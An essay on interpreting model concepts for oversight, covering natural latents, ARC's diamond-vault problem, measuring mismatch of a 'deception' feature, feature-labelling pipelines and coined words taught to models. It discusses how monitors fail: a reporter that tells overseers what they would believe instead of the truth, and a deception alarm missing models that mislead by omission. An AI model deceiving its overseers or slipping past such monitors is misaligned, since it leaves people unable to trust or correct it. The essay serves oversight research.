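Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, approach the question mathematically. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each observe two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent, a variable that nobody observes directly. Alice's is $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda^B$. Their theorem states when Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever latent he uses. It has three conditions:

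- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in $X_1$ and $X_2$. They may disagree about the rest of the world.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between the two parts. Once we know its value, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

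- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough on its own to work out Alice's latent, so $\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an example. We can measure it in any small region of the gas, and once we know it, the detailed state of one region gives almost no further information about that of a distant one.

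The proof is that both parts of the world contain the information in Alice's latent (redundancy), and Bob's latent must contain any information the parts share (mediation), so his latent determines hers. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, and Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each part determines her latent.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips came up heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority as the first. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about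 the first majority.

In oversight, Alice is the model and Bob is the overseer. If the model's concept is a natural latent and the overseer's concepts fully explain the same connection, then the overseer's concepts determine the model's. But agreement fails wherever the model predicts the world better than people do, which is where Hewitt and colleagues expect problems. Mediation fails if the overseer has noticed a connection but cannot explain it. Redundancy fails if the model's concept depends on details that appear in only one part of the world. Wentworth and Lorell note that natural latents do not always exist. Even when they do, the agents have to work out which words refer to which latents, and the theorem does not limit how complicated the translation can be.

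In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, described a further difficulty. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. The AI's internal state might reflect the theft even though people watching the camera see nothing wrong. The Center asked how to train a "reporter" that reads this state and truthfully answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

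The obvious method, training the reporter on cases where people know the answer, may not find a correct translation of the AI's state even if one exists. A reporter that predicts what a human viewer would believe could give the same answers in all those cases as one that translates the state. The two would differ only when people were fooled, which is when the overseer most needs the truth. The AI might also represent the vault in terms with no simple counterpart to "diamond". Testing a model concept against human labels has the same problem, since the labels include people's mistakes. It helps to use cases where the truth is known independently, such as stories written for the test.

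### Counting the mismatch

To check whether a particular label is right, researchers can start with the human concept that seems nearest and compare it with the model's, case by case. They need a collection of passages, a rule for when the component they are studying "fires" (usually a score above some threshold), and people who decide separately whether the human concept applies. The collection should include passages where the component fires and passages where the human concept applies. If researchers read only the highest-scoring passages, they will see where the component fires outside the human concept, but not where the concept applies and the component fails to fire.

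Two numbers summarise the comparison. If $M$ is the set of passages on which the component fires and $H$ is the set to which people apply the concept, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}$$

Precision is the share of the component's passages that fit the human concept, and recall is the share of the human concept's passages that the component catches. Together they distinguish four kinds of mismatch.

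| Model concept | What happens | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader | It covers the human concept and other cases too | Below 1 | About 1 |
| Narrower | It covers only part of the human concept | About 1 | Below 1 |
| Overlapping | It covers part of the human concept and other cases too | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Absent from human concepts | No human concept tried matches better than chance | Near chance | Near chance |

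Suppose that out of 10,000 passages, a component fires on 400, people call 500 "deception", and 200 are in both groups.

| | People call it deception | People do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component fires | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Component does not fire | 300 | 9,300 | 9,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is 200/400, or 0.5, and recall is 200/500, or 0.4, so the concepts overlap. Chance alone would put only about 20 passages in both groups. But "deception" is a poor label, because half the passages the component fires on are not deceptive, and it misses most of those that are. Overall agreement is misleading here. The component matches the human readers' labels on 9,500 of the 10,000 passages, or 95 per cent, but a component that never fired would match them on just as many.

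The counts show that the label is wrong, but someone has to read the passages to find out why. Suppose 180 of the 200 extra passages contain statements that the speaker knows are false but that nobody would call deceptive, such as jokes, bluffs in a card game and lines in a play. Suppose also that in 270 of the 300 missed passages, someone misleads others without saying anything false, for example by leaving out a fee. The component then appears to track knowingly false statements, whatever their purpose.

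Researchers can test this guess by counting again. Suppose knowingly false statements appear in 190 of the 200 shared passages, 180 of the extra ones, 30 of the missed ones and 20 of the remaining 9,300. That makes 420 passages, and the component fires on 370 of them. Precision rises to 370/400, or 0.93, and recall to 370/420, or 0.88. Because the researchers chose the new description after reading these passages, they should confirm it on fresh ones.

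If an overseer used the component as an alarm for deception, the extra passages would waste her time, but the missed ones would give her false confidence, because the alarm would not go off when a model misled people by omission.

The numbers also depend on the collection. If the researchers had used 5,000 deceptive passages and 5,000 others, and the component's firing rate within each group had stayed the same, it would have fired on 2,000 of the deceptive passages and about 105 of the others. Precision would have been 0.95 instead of 0.5, even though the component was the same. Precision therefore means little unless the collection resembles the material the overseer will see. Raising the threshold also changes the numbers, usually making a concept look narrower. If two careful readers agree on only 80 per cent of the passages that either calls deceptive, nobody should expect the component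 to match one of them perfectly.

"Absent" is the hardest verdict to justify, because it depends on which human concepts the researchers tried. If they had tested only black and white stones on the Othello model, they would have missed "mine" and "yours". When every candidate matches poorly, the component may also be a mixture of several concepts, or an artefact of the method that found it. Before deciding that people lack the concept, researchers should try candidates that differ in point of view as well as in breadth, and check that changing the component changes the model's behaviour in a consistent way. For AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues were also able to score a concept's novelty against a large record of human games. Researchers can then use the typologists' grid, with finer cases as its rows, to see where each candidate fails.

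### When known concepts do not fit together

Counting requires a component to examine. An overseer may instead have several human concepts that each seem to work but relate to one another unexpectedly. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) treat this as a possible sign of a missing concept.

They illustrate this with someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance from the North Pole and distance from the South Pole. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a traveller who descends into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once. The person lacks the concept of depth, and without it can't explain how both distances could shrink together.

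Parisini and colleagues look for such cases by training three small networks on a model's activations. The first, a concept bottleneck model, predicts concepts that people chose and then answers a yes-or-no question from those concepts alone. It gives each known concept a direction. The second, a sparse autoencoder, supplies a dictionary of unnamed directions. The third, an unrestricted classifier, learns to answer the same question and shows which changes in the activations affect the answer.

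This last network is needed because two directions can look unrelated in general and still push the answer the same way. Parisini and colleagues therefore weight their comparisons by

$$\bar F = \operatorname{average}\big[\,p\,(1-p)\,g\,g^\top\,\big]$$

where $p$ is the classifier's probability of "yes" for an activation and $g$ is the direction in which its score for "yes" rises fastest. They average over activations where $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, since small changes there are most likely to alter the answer. With this weighting, they compute a similarity between −1 and 1 for each pair of directions. Let $Z$ be the similarity between two known concepts, and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be their similarities to an unnamed direction. The three are frustrated if

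$$\operatorname{sign}(Z) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_1 S_2)$$

For example, suppose $Z$ is −0.1, so the two known concepts slightly oppose each other, while $S_1$ is −0.7 and $S_2$ is −0.6. Both known concepts oppose the unnamed direction, which suggests that they should go together, but they do not. The product of $S_1$ and $S_2$, 0.42, measures the strength of the conflict. The score for a pair of known concepts is the largest such product in the dictionary, or zero if there is no conflict.

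Parisini and colleagues call this a "contradiction", which is a little strong. Three quantities can all be mildly opposed to one another without being inconsistent, which is why the geometry keeps the score below 0.5. Frustration is better understood as a conflict with what someone would expect if the known concepts were a complete explanation.

The method worked imperfectly in simulations. In 50 simulations of each kind of Earth, the average score was 0.20 for the round one and 0.13 for the flat one, even though depth should cause no frustration on a flat Earth. Comparisons without the special weighting did not distinguish the two. In another 600 artificial datasets, the score averaged 0.037 when hidden concepts conflicted with the known ones, 0.028 when they reinforced them and 0.016 when they were unrelated. A raised score may therefore mean only that a hidden concept is related to the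 known ones. Bottleneck models were 70 per cent accurate in the conflicting case and 72 per cent in the reinforcing one, while unrestricted classifiers were about 94 per cent accurate in both.

Parisini and colleagues also tried two real tasks. To detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, they started with positive and negative sentiment, then added emotional intensity, which rises with both. Average frustration between the first two concepts fell from 0.045 to 0.005. To tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs, they started with white upperparts and a gull-like shape, then added a solid wing pattern, and frustration fell from 0.068 to 0.006. Both drops in frustration were barely statistically significant (p = 0.0488), in ten rounds of testing that reused much of the same data. Accuracy rose from 73 to 81 per cent for sarcasm and from 64 to 76 per cent for birds, but neither gain was significant.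 The researchers did not report results for adding an unrelated third concept, so some of the improvement may have come from having three concepts instead of two.

In both tasks, the researchers already knew and had named the missing concept. They showed that putting it back reduces frustration. Showing this is easier than discovering a concept nobody has thought of. For an overseer, the method is most useful for deciding where to look. It identifies the dictionary entry behind the strongest conflict, and researchers can then compare that entry with human concepts by counting cases.

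## Using the nearest human word

The simplest way to explain a model concept is to pick the human word that fits it best and accept the mismatch. Interpretability researchers do this whenever they label a feature, which is an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Another language model usually writes the labels because sparse autoencoders now routinely produce between 100,000 and 10 million features per model (McCann, 2026, *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*).

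### The labelling pipeline

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write labels for 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. A neuron is a single number the model computes in one layer. According to *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), other researchers then applied similar techniques to sparse autoencoders.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a recent version. The researchers run articles totalling about 500,000 tokens through the model and record where each feature fires. For each feature, they take up to ten of the highest-scoring passages, plus five from each quarter of the range of scores to include weak activations. Each passage is the token on which the feature fired and up to 32 tokens before it. A language model then writes one sentence describing what the passages share.

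Instructions to the labelling model vary. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has it describe one general pattern, such as a topic, style or intent, in at most 30 words and leave out incidental words. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) adds a filter against vague labels, such as "things" or "terms", and lists of unrelated words.

Researchers then test the label on articles that the labelling model has not seen. A second model gets the label and some new passages, but not the activations, and predicts how the feature behaves. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes the three main tests researchers use.

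| Test | What the second model gets | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The label and a passage | Whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage |
| Fuzzing | The label and a passage with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens are examples of what the label describes |
| Simulation | The label and a passage | How strongly the feature fires on each token |

Suppose the label is "days of the week" and the sentence is "I have a music class every Wednesday evening". In detection, the right answer is yes if the feature fires anywhere in the sentence. In fuzzing, the second model should accept a mark on "Wednesday" and reject one on "music". In simulation, it should predict a high number for "Wednesday" and about zero for every other token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

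The choice of test passages matters as much as the choice of test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 passages on which the feature fires and 50 random ones on which it does not, plus up to 50 harder ones on which a similar feature fires but this one does not. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels and test the other's.

Labelling and scoring features is cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) did both for 540 features at a cost of about $50, of which only $5 went on writing the labels.

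### How "Dainichi" misled both sides

A label can sound right to everyone involved and still be wrong. The Jesuit missionary Francis Xavier landed at Kagoshima in August 1549 with an interpreter, Anjirō, a Japanese convert who had described Buddhism to the Jesuits in Christian terms. App's *St. Francis Xavier's Discovery of Japanese Buddhism* explains that Anjirō did the reverse in Japan and called God Dainichi, the Great Sun Buddha. This was a reasonable approximation because Dainichi is the chief object of reverence in Shingon Buddhism, whose followers regard him as the source of the entire universe.

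The Jesuits also tended to expect a match, because they believed that all peoples had inherited some knowledge of the true God and that the apostle Thomas had preached across Asia. *Saints, Sects, and (Holy) Sites*, by D'Ortia, Dolce and Pinto, describes how the Jesuits therefore looked for remnants of Christianity in Japanese beliefs.

Xavier's listeners took him and his companions for Buddhist monks who had come from India, the home of Buddhism, to preach devotion to Dainichi. In 1551, a Zen abbot told the ruler of Yamaguchi that Shingon was the only school that prevailed in India. App thinks the abbot can only have concluded this from Xavier's party. Xavier had expected the Buddhist clergy to persecute him, but he reported that people took great delight in hearing about God.

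Historians have disagreed about how much the Jesuits knew. Hans Haas suspected them of posing as Buddhists, while Georg Schurhammer thought that Xavier knowingly accepted an imperfect word. App argues that neither the Jesuits nor the Japanese had noticed the mismatch, so neither could have exploited it. App relies on letters from the time and distrusts the popular story of Xavier's sudden realisation, which another Jesuit, Luís Fróis, wrote down decades later.

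Xavier most likely discovered the problem in Yamaguchi in the spring or summer of 1551. His colleague Juan Fernández had learned some Japanese by then, and App gives even more weight to educated local sympathisers who explained Buddhist doctrine to the missionaries. D'Ortia and colleagues call the name a "dangerous mistranslation". The Jesuits switched to the Latin word *Deus*, but some Japanese told Xavier that it was the same as *daiuso*, "great lie". The switch also did not quickly correct the old impression. In September 1552, a new ruler of Yamaguchi renewed the Jesuits' permit, which allowed the monks from the West to spread the Buddhist teaching.

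The friendly reception was not evidence that "Dainichi" was a good translation, since people were agreeing with something Xavier did not mean. Translating the word back would not have exposed the error, because Anjirō used the same equivalents in both directions. Researchers who label features have a better check, because they can compare a label with the feature's activations, though it is easy to do this badly.

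### How accurate the labels are

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked the labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with the best labels, those that had scored at least 0.8 in simulation. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and use each in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the label.

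On average, the neurons fired on 64 per cent of the passages that fitted their labels (recall, as defined in the previous section), and the labels fitted 50 per cent of the passages on which the neurons fired (precision). Huang and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

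Such labels could still score above 0.8 because the simulation test used only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", so that half of what the label covers is wrong. The error will show only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all passages do, the chance of this is

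$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

When one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test will miss the error 99.5 per cent of the time.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses its neurons as their labels describe. For example, GPT-2 XL should continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried such swaps on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random.

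This was a test of 2023 labels on single neurons, which often take part in many concepts at once. Labels for sparse autoencoder features should be more accurate, but it is hard to say how accurate they currently are because the scores themselves are in doubt. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing tests for 500 features of the model GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of firing passages and the share of non-firing passages that the scorer identifies correctly. The language models that did the scoring reached 0.838, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

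Chen then wrote a rule that counts only the marked tokens, ignoring the label and the text. The software that prepared the tests had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in non-firing passages and 1.9 in firing ones. A rule given the number of marks each non-firing passage received scored 0.969. Another rule, which used only the marks, scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

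Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and the one scorer tested performed at the same level without the giveaway. The scores may therefore reflect the quality of the labels, but nobody could tell from the scores alone. A comparison with the wrong labels is more informative. Chen had a commercial decision model simulate 49 features on ordinary stretches of text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right labels, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among the features. The labels therefore carry information about the features, though a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Part of this shortfall may come from the simulator rather than the labels.

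A label may predict a feature well without describing anything the model has learned. McCann cites work in which features from models with random weights scored about as well as features from trained models.

### Labels that are too broad

The label for the neuron that fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" was too broad. Broad labels also make different features look alike. McCann analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. They gave the most common label, "plural nouns", to 101 features.

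We can measure how much a reader still doesn't know after reading a label. If $n_a$ features have the label $a$ and there are $N$ features in all, the average uncertainty that remains about which feature it is, in bits, is

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

For this collection, $H$ is 2.85 bits, which is as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely features ($2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$).

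That figure may be too high for a typical dictionary. Most of the common labels in the collection concern singular and plural, and "plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of the 2.85 bits. The 101 features also come from 18 layers, so a reader who knows the layer can tell many of them apart. Some may well track the same distinction at different stages of processing. But the experts' notes record differences that the label leaves out, such as one feature firing in algebra and another in scientific writing. McCann expects automatic labels to be at least as repetitive as the experts' but did not test this.

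McCann proposes catching this fault by testing each label against the feature's nearest neighbours. The researcher pairs a passage that activates only the feature with one that activates only its neighbour, and a language model judges which passage fits the label better. If the label fits both features equally well, the model will choose correctly for only about half of the pairs, even if the label does well in ordinary detection. The harder passages in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* serve much the same purpose.

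### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

If the labelling model sees only the highest-scoring passages, its label may not hold for the rest. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how badly such labels can fail in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and looked at the ten sentences in a collection that activated a given neuron most strongly.

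In a collection of Quora questions, neuron 221's top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher with only one of these collections would have confidently written a label that failed on the other two.

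Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether this was typical. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons, against 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Randomly chosen directions did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82 per cent of their sets.

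Geometry partly explains this. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences from one collection that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to each other, and so to be similar, even if the direction doesn't represent a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues did also find some directions along which certain words became steadily more or less common, so some of the patterns were real.

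Current pipelines guard against this by including weaker activations, but all the passages may still come from one kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise on several collections of text.

### Labels that bring their own associations

A label may pick out the right passages and still mislead people through its associations. For example, "manipulation" might mislead them where "persuasion" would not. None of the three scoring tests can detect this, because two labels get the same score if they lead a scorer to choose the same passages.

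The sentiment neuron is a mild example. Its value tracks film review ratings, but "sentiment" suggests more, because people use the word for feelings and opinions that somebody holds. Hewitt and colleagues think researchers tend to over-read in this way because they want to find human-like concepts in models. The Jesuits who hoped to find traces of Christianity in Japan made the same mistake.

Words that imply intent are riskier. A feature labelled "deception" may fire because the model is processing a story about someone lying, but an overseer could easily conclude that the model itself is lying. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people make such inferences. In a classic experiment, people who watched simple shapes move around a screen described pursuit, conflict and fear. Freire and colleagues point out that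 even a verb such as "says" implies that a model means something, and that experts also use such language, which assumes the understanding that is in dispute. They conclude that each psychological description of a model needs evidence for the particular capacity it names, not that all such descriptions are wrong.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, make a related objection to features themselves. They argue that researchers have to simplify a model to make it legible, and that readers can mistake the resulting categories for the model's own. They contrast this with a clinic that scores patients with chest pain. An abnormal heart trace adds 1 point, a raised level of troponin (a protein in the blood) adds 1, being over 65 adds 0.5, and a clear cause outside the heart subtracts 1. Anyone with at least 2 points sees a cardiologist the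 same day. A raised troponin result would take a patient over 65 with an abnormal trace from 1.5 points to 2.5, enough for a same-day appointment. The clinic calculates the score from the named factors, so staff know exactly what changing one of them will do. A feature label looks like one of these factors, but a person or another model chose it afterwards, and it does not guarantee any particular effect.

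Both papers rely on argument and on other people's research. Neither tests how overseers read feature labels, so we don't know how often these associations lead to a wrong decision. I would still take the risk seriously for words like "deception", because overseers are most likely to act on those.

### When a rough label is good enough

Approximate labels are still useful because nobody can study a million features closely. An overseer who wants to know how a model handles deception can start by searching the labels for "deception". This might produce a few dozen candidates, which researchers can then compare with the human concept by counting cases. Even a label with many errors can help with this. Huang and colleagues accept that GPT-4's labels can help researchers explore hypotheses, and Pafla and colleagues say that simplified pictures of a model can be valuable for analysis and debugging.

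Searching feature labels is better at finding features than at ruling them out. If the relevant feature has the wrong label, it won't appear among the candidates, and the overseer won't know it is missing. A search that finds no deception feature therefore doesn't show that the model has no concept of deception.

A label that will affect a decision needs repair, and the smallest repair is to add a qualifier. McCann found notes on 70 of the 722 hand-labelled features, and 39 of these notes contained hedges such as "mostly", "mainly" or "except". Pipelines that keep only the short label lose this information. Qualifiers can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues quote the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron fires on question marks. More than 30 per cent of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". In the label "pizza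 and related food items", the related items could be toppings or all of Italian cooking.

Another fix is to add a subscript M to the human word, as Hewitt and colleagues would do with "sentiment", to mark it as the model's version of the concept. This takes almost no effort, but the subscript doesn't show where the model's meaning differs from the human one, and readers will probably stop noticing it if every label in a dictionary has one.

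The most useful fix is to list the known differences between the word and the model's concept, with numbers. For the hypothetical "deception" component in the previous section, the list might look like this:

| $\text{deception}_M$ | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Also fires on jokes, bluffs in card games and lines in plays | 180 of the 400 passages on which it fires |
| Misses people who mislead others without saying anything false | 270 of the 500 passages that people call deceptive |

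Someone has to read hundreds of passages to produce such a list, so it is worth making only for the few labels that a decision depends on.

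## Introducing a new word

When every existing word would be misleading, an overseer can use a new one. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people cannot understand AI without coining words for its concepts.

A new word is shorter than the description it replaces. Chess players say "fork" and "pin" so that they don't have to describe the position of several pieces each time. A new word can also be combined with others, as *house* is in *houseboat* and *courthouse*. If people had a word for what a model counts as a good answer, they could combine it with "brief" to ask for an answer that is both.

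Hewitt and colleagues also think that coining words would lead researchers towards a useful level of detail. People have no word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table because they would not use it often enough. Few words are as general as *thing*, because listeners learn so little from such words. A good word for a model concept would fall between these extremes, as *doomscroll* and *vibe* do. But words survive only if speakers keep using them. A word that a research team coins for one direction in a model has not been tested this way, so it may well be too narrow or too vague.

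Last, they argue that a new label encourages people to treat a concept as unfamiliar. The subscript in "sentiment$_M$" has the same purpose. Freire and colleagues are more selective and think new terms become useful when existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved. By that standard, "transit infrastructure" does not need replacing, because adding a note about wormholes would be enough.

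### Does a long description do the same job?

Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that people don't need new words because they can use longer descriptions with existing ones. They concede that such a description may exist for every concept, but say it could be long and cumbersome. They give the example of having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house".

The example works because English speakers already know what a house is. A reader who meets a word coined for a model's concept doesn't have that knowledge, so she still needs a description or examples. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. They add that a successful new word refers to something just beyond what its users already understand, as AlphaZero's chess concepts were for the grandmasters.

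An overseer who will meet a concept in only one report is better off with just a description of it. A new word is worth learning if the concept keeps coming up, or if researchers need to refer to something that nobody can yet describe.

### Teaching the word to a model

A coined word would be more useful if the model could respond to it too. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to add one to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. The method has four steps:

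1. The researchers freeze the model, so that training cannot change any of its existing parameters.
2. They add one token to the vocabulary and give it an embedding, which here means the list of numbers that the model looks up for a token before the first layer. They copy the starting values from a neutral word, such as "accurate" or "single".
3. They collect pairs of responses to the same request, which is an ordinary question followed by "Give me a … answer", with the new token in the gap. The chosen response has the property that the word should stand for. The rejected response is the kind that the model gives by default.
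4. They adjust the numbers in the new embedding, and nothing else, until the model favours the chosen responses.

The training data for each of seven simple concepts covered 700 questions, with three responses sampled per question. A stronger model wrote the chosen responses by following an instruction, such as to flatter the user as much as possible. Gemma's training data did not include this instruction, so the new token had to elicit the behavior instead.

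Let $\Delta_c$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response, and $\Delta_r$ the same amount for the rejected one. Training tries to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big) - \log \sigma(\beta \Delta_c)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant that the researchers choose. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is 1.39. If $\beta$ is 0.2, raising the chosen response by 10 and lowering the rejected one by 10 brings the loss down to 0.15. Lowering the chosen response by 5 and the rejected one by 25 opens the same gap of 20 between them, but leaves the loss at 1.33. The second term is responsible for this difference. It prevents the training from succeeding simply by making both responses improbable.

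Because the rest of the model is frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. To measure what happens when the word is present, Hewitt and colleagues calculated how much of the distance to the training data it covers:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{training data score} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training data averaged 1.2. The trained word cut the average to about 2 sentences, closing 98 per cent of the gap. Across all seven concepts, the trained words closed an average of 92 per cent of the gap. Six closed at least 95 per cent, but the word for long answers closed only 36 per cent.

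Some models can learn a word from examples in the prompt, without any training. With ten examples, Gemma closed only 46 per cent of the gap on five of the concepts, but the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96 per cent.

The trained words also depended on the sentence in which Gemma had learned them. They closed an average of 75 per cent of the gap across several wordings of the request, and 52 per cent when a request contained two of them. Training on a variety of phrasings raised these figures to 96 and 76 per cent. This training matters if people are to use new words in different sentences and combine them freely.

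Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried the method on another small model, Mistral 7B. They trained the word "~short" for answers under 50 words and "~kidmode" for answers that suit a schoolchild. They also gave the unmodified model the plain-English instructions behind the training data.

| Request | Gap closed on shortness | Gap closed on child-friendliness |
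|---|---|---|
| The trained word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| The plain-English instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| Both trained words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The new words were not clearly better than English for one concept and were worse for the other. This supports the objection that a description is enough, at least for concepts that people can already describe. The last row also gives little support for combining words, although Park and colleagues trained each word on a single phrasing, which had caused problems with Gemma too.

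### Words for a model's own distinctions

To learn whether a new word can fill a lexical gap, researchers need a concept that people can't simply name, unlike brevity, flattery or child-friendliness. Hewitt and colleagues made a first attempt in their position paper. They had a Gemma model answer the same questions several times and score its own answers, then trained a word, "good$_M$", on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for an "extremely good$_M$" tiramisu recipe, the model wrote an effusive one, but it refused on safety grounds to give an "extremely not good$_M$" response.

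This was a clue to the model's standards, because refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers. Across 50 samples of each kind, the model gave "extremely good$_M$" responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and "extremely not good$_M$" responses 3.2. The difference is modest, and comparing a word with its negation doesn't show whether the word produces better answers than an ordinary prompt would.

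The later paper includes an example closer to a concept with no human name. The researchers trained a word, "likely", for answers that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer to the same question. People can understand this definition, but they can't tell from reading two answers which one Gemini would rate as more probable. The researchers trained "likely" together with words for short answers and answers with many numerals.

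When asked for a "likely" answer, Gemma produced one 67 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent when shown five examples instead. Gemma had evidently learned something about the concept that it could not learn from the examples.

The model may mostly have learned to be brief. When the researchers asked only for a "short" answer, the result was "likely" 72 per cent of the time, more often than when they asked for "likely" itself. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the word does more than shorten answers, because only 4 per cent of answers were short when they asked for "likely" and "numerical" together. But only 24 per cent of the answers in that condition were "likely". That is still more than the 11 per cent from examples, so the word probably carries some meaning beyond brevity, though much less than one would infer from the headline figure.

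### Asking the model what the word means

Once a model responds to a new word, people can ask it for a definition, which Hewitt and colleagues call a self-verbalization. They did not expect this to work, since Gemma had seen examples of the behaviour but no description of it. But when they asked about the word for incorrect answers, Gemma wrote that such responses showed a complete lack of understanding of the prompt.

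A model can also make up a definition, so they check each one with a plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the request with the model's description of it and measure how much of the gap the description closes. For single-word descriptions, they ask Gemma for synonyms. For longer ones, they ask Gemma twelve questions and have Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the answers into an instruction.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
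|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves, while most of the synonyms did badly. Without the single-sentence concept, the average for the first synonym falls to 15 per cent.

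When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, its reply falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. They then added "Give me a lack answer" after questions to Gemma, and its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65 per cent of the gap. The same instruction cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

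Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects models much as the new word does, though the two words seem unrelated to human readers. Asking for "a record answer" left the average at 42.8 sentences, so the odd phrasing alone does not explain the effect. It is less certain that only machines respond to "lack" this way, because nobody gave the same request to people. Some people might also have guessed that a "lack answer" should leave most things out.

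A machine-only synonym is a poor explanation even if it passes the plug-in evaluation, because an overseer who reads that a model is giving "lack answers" learns almost nothing.

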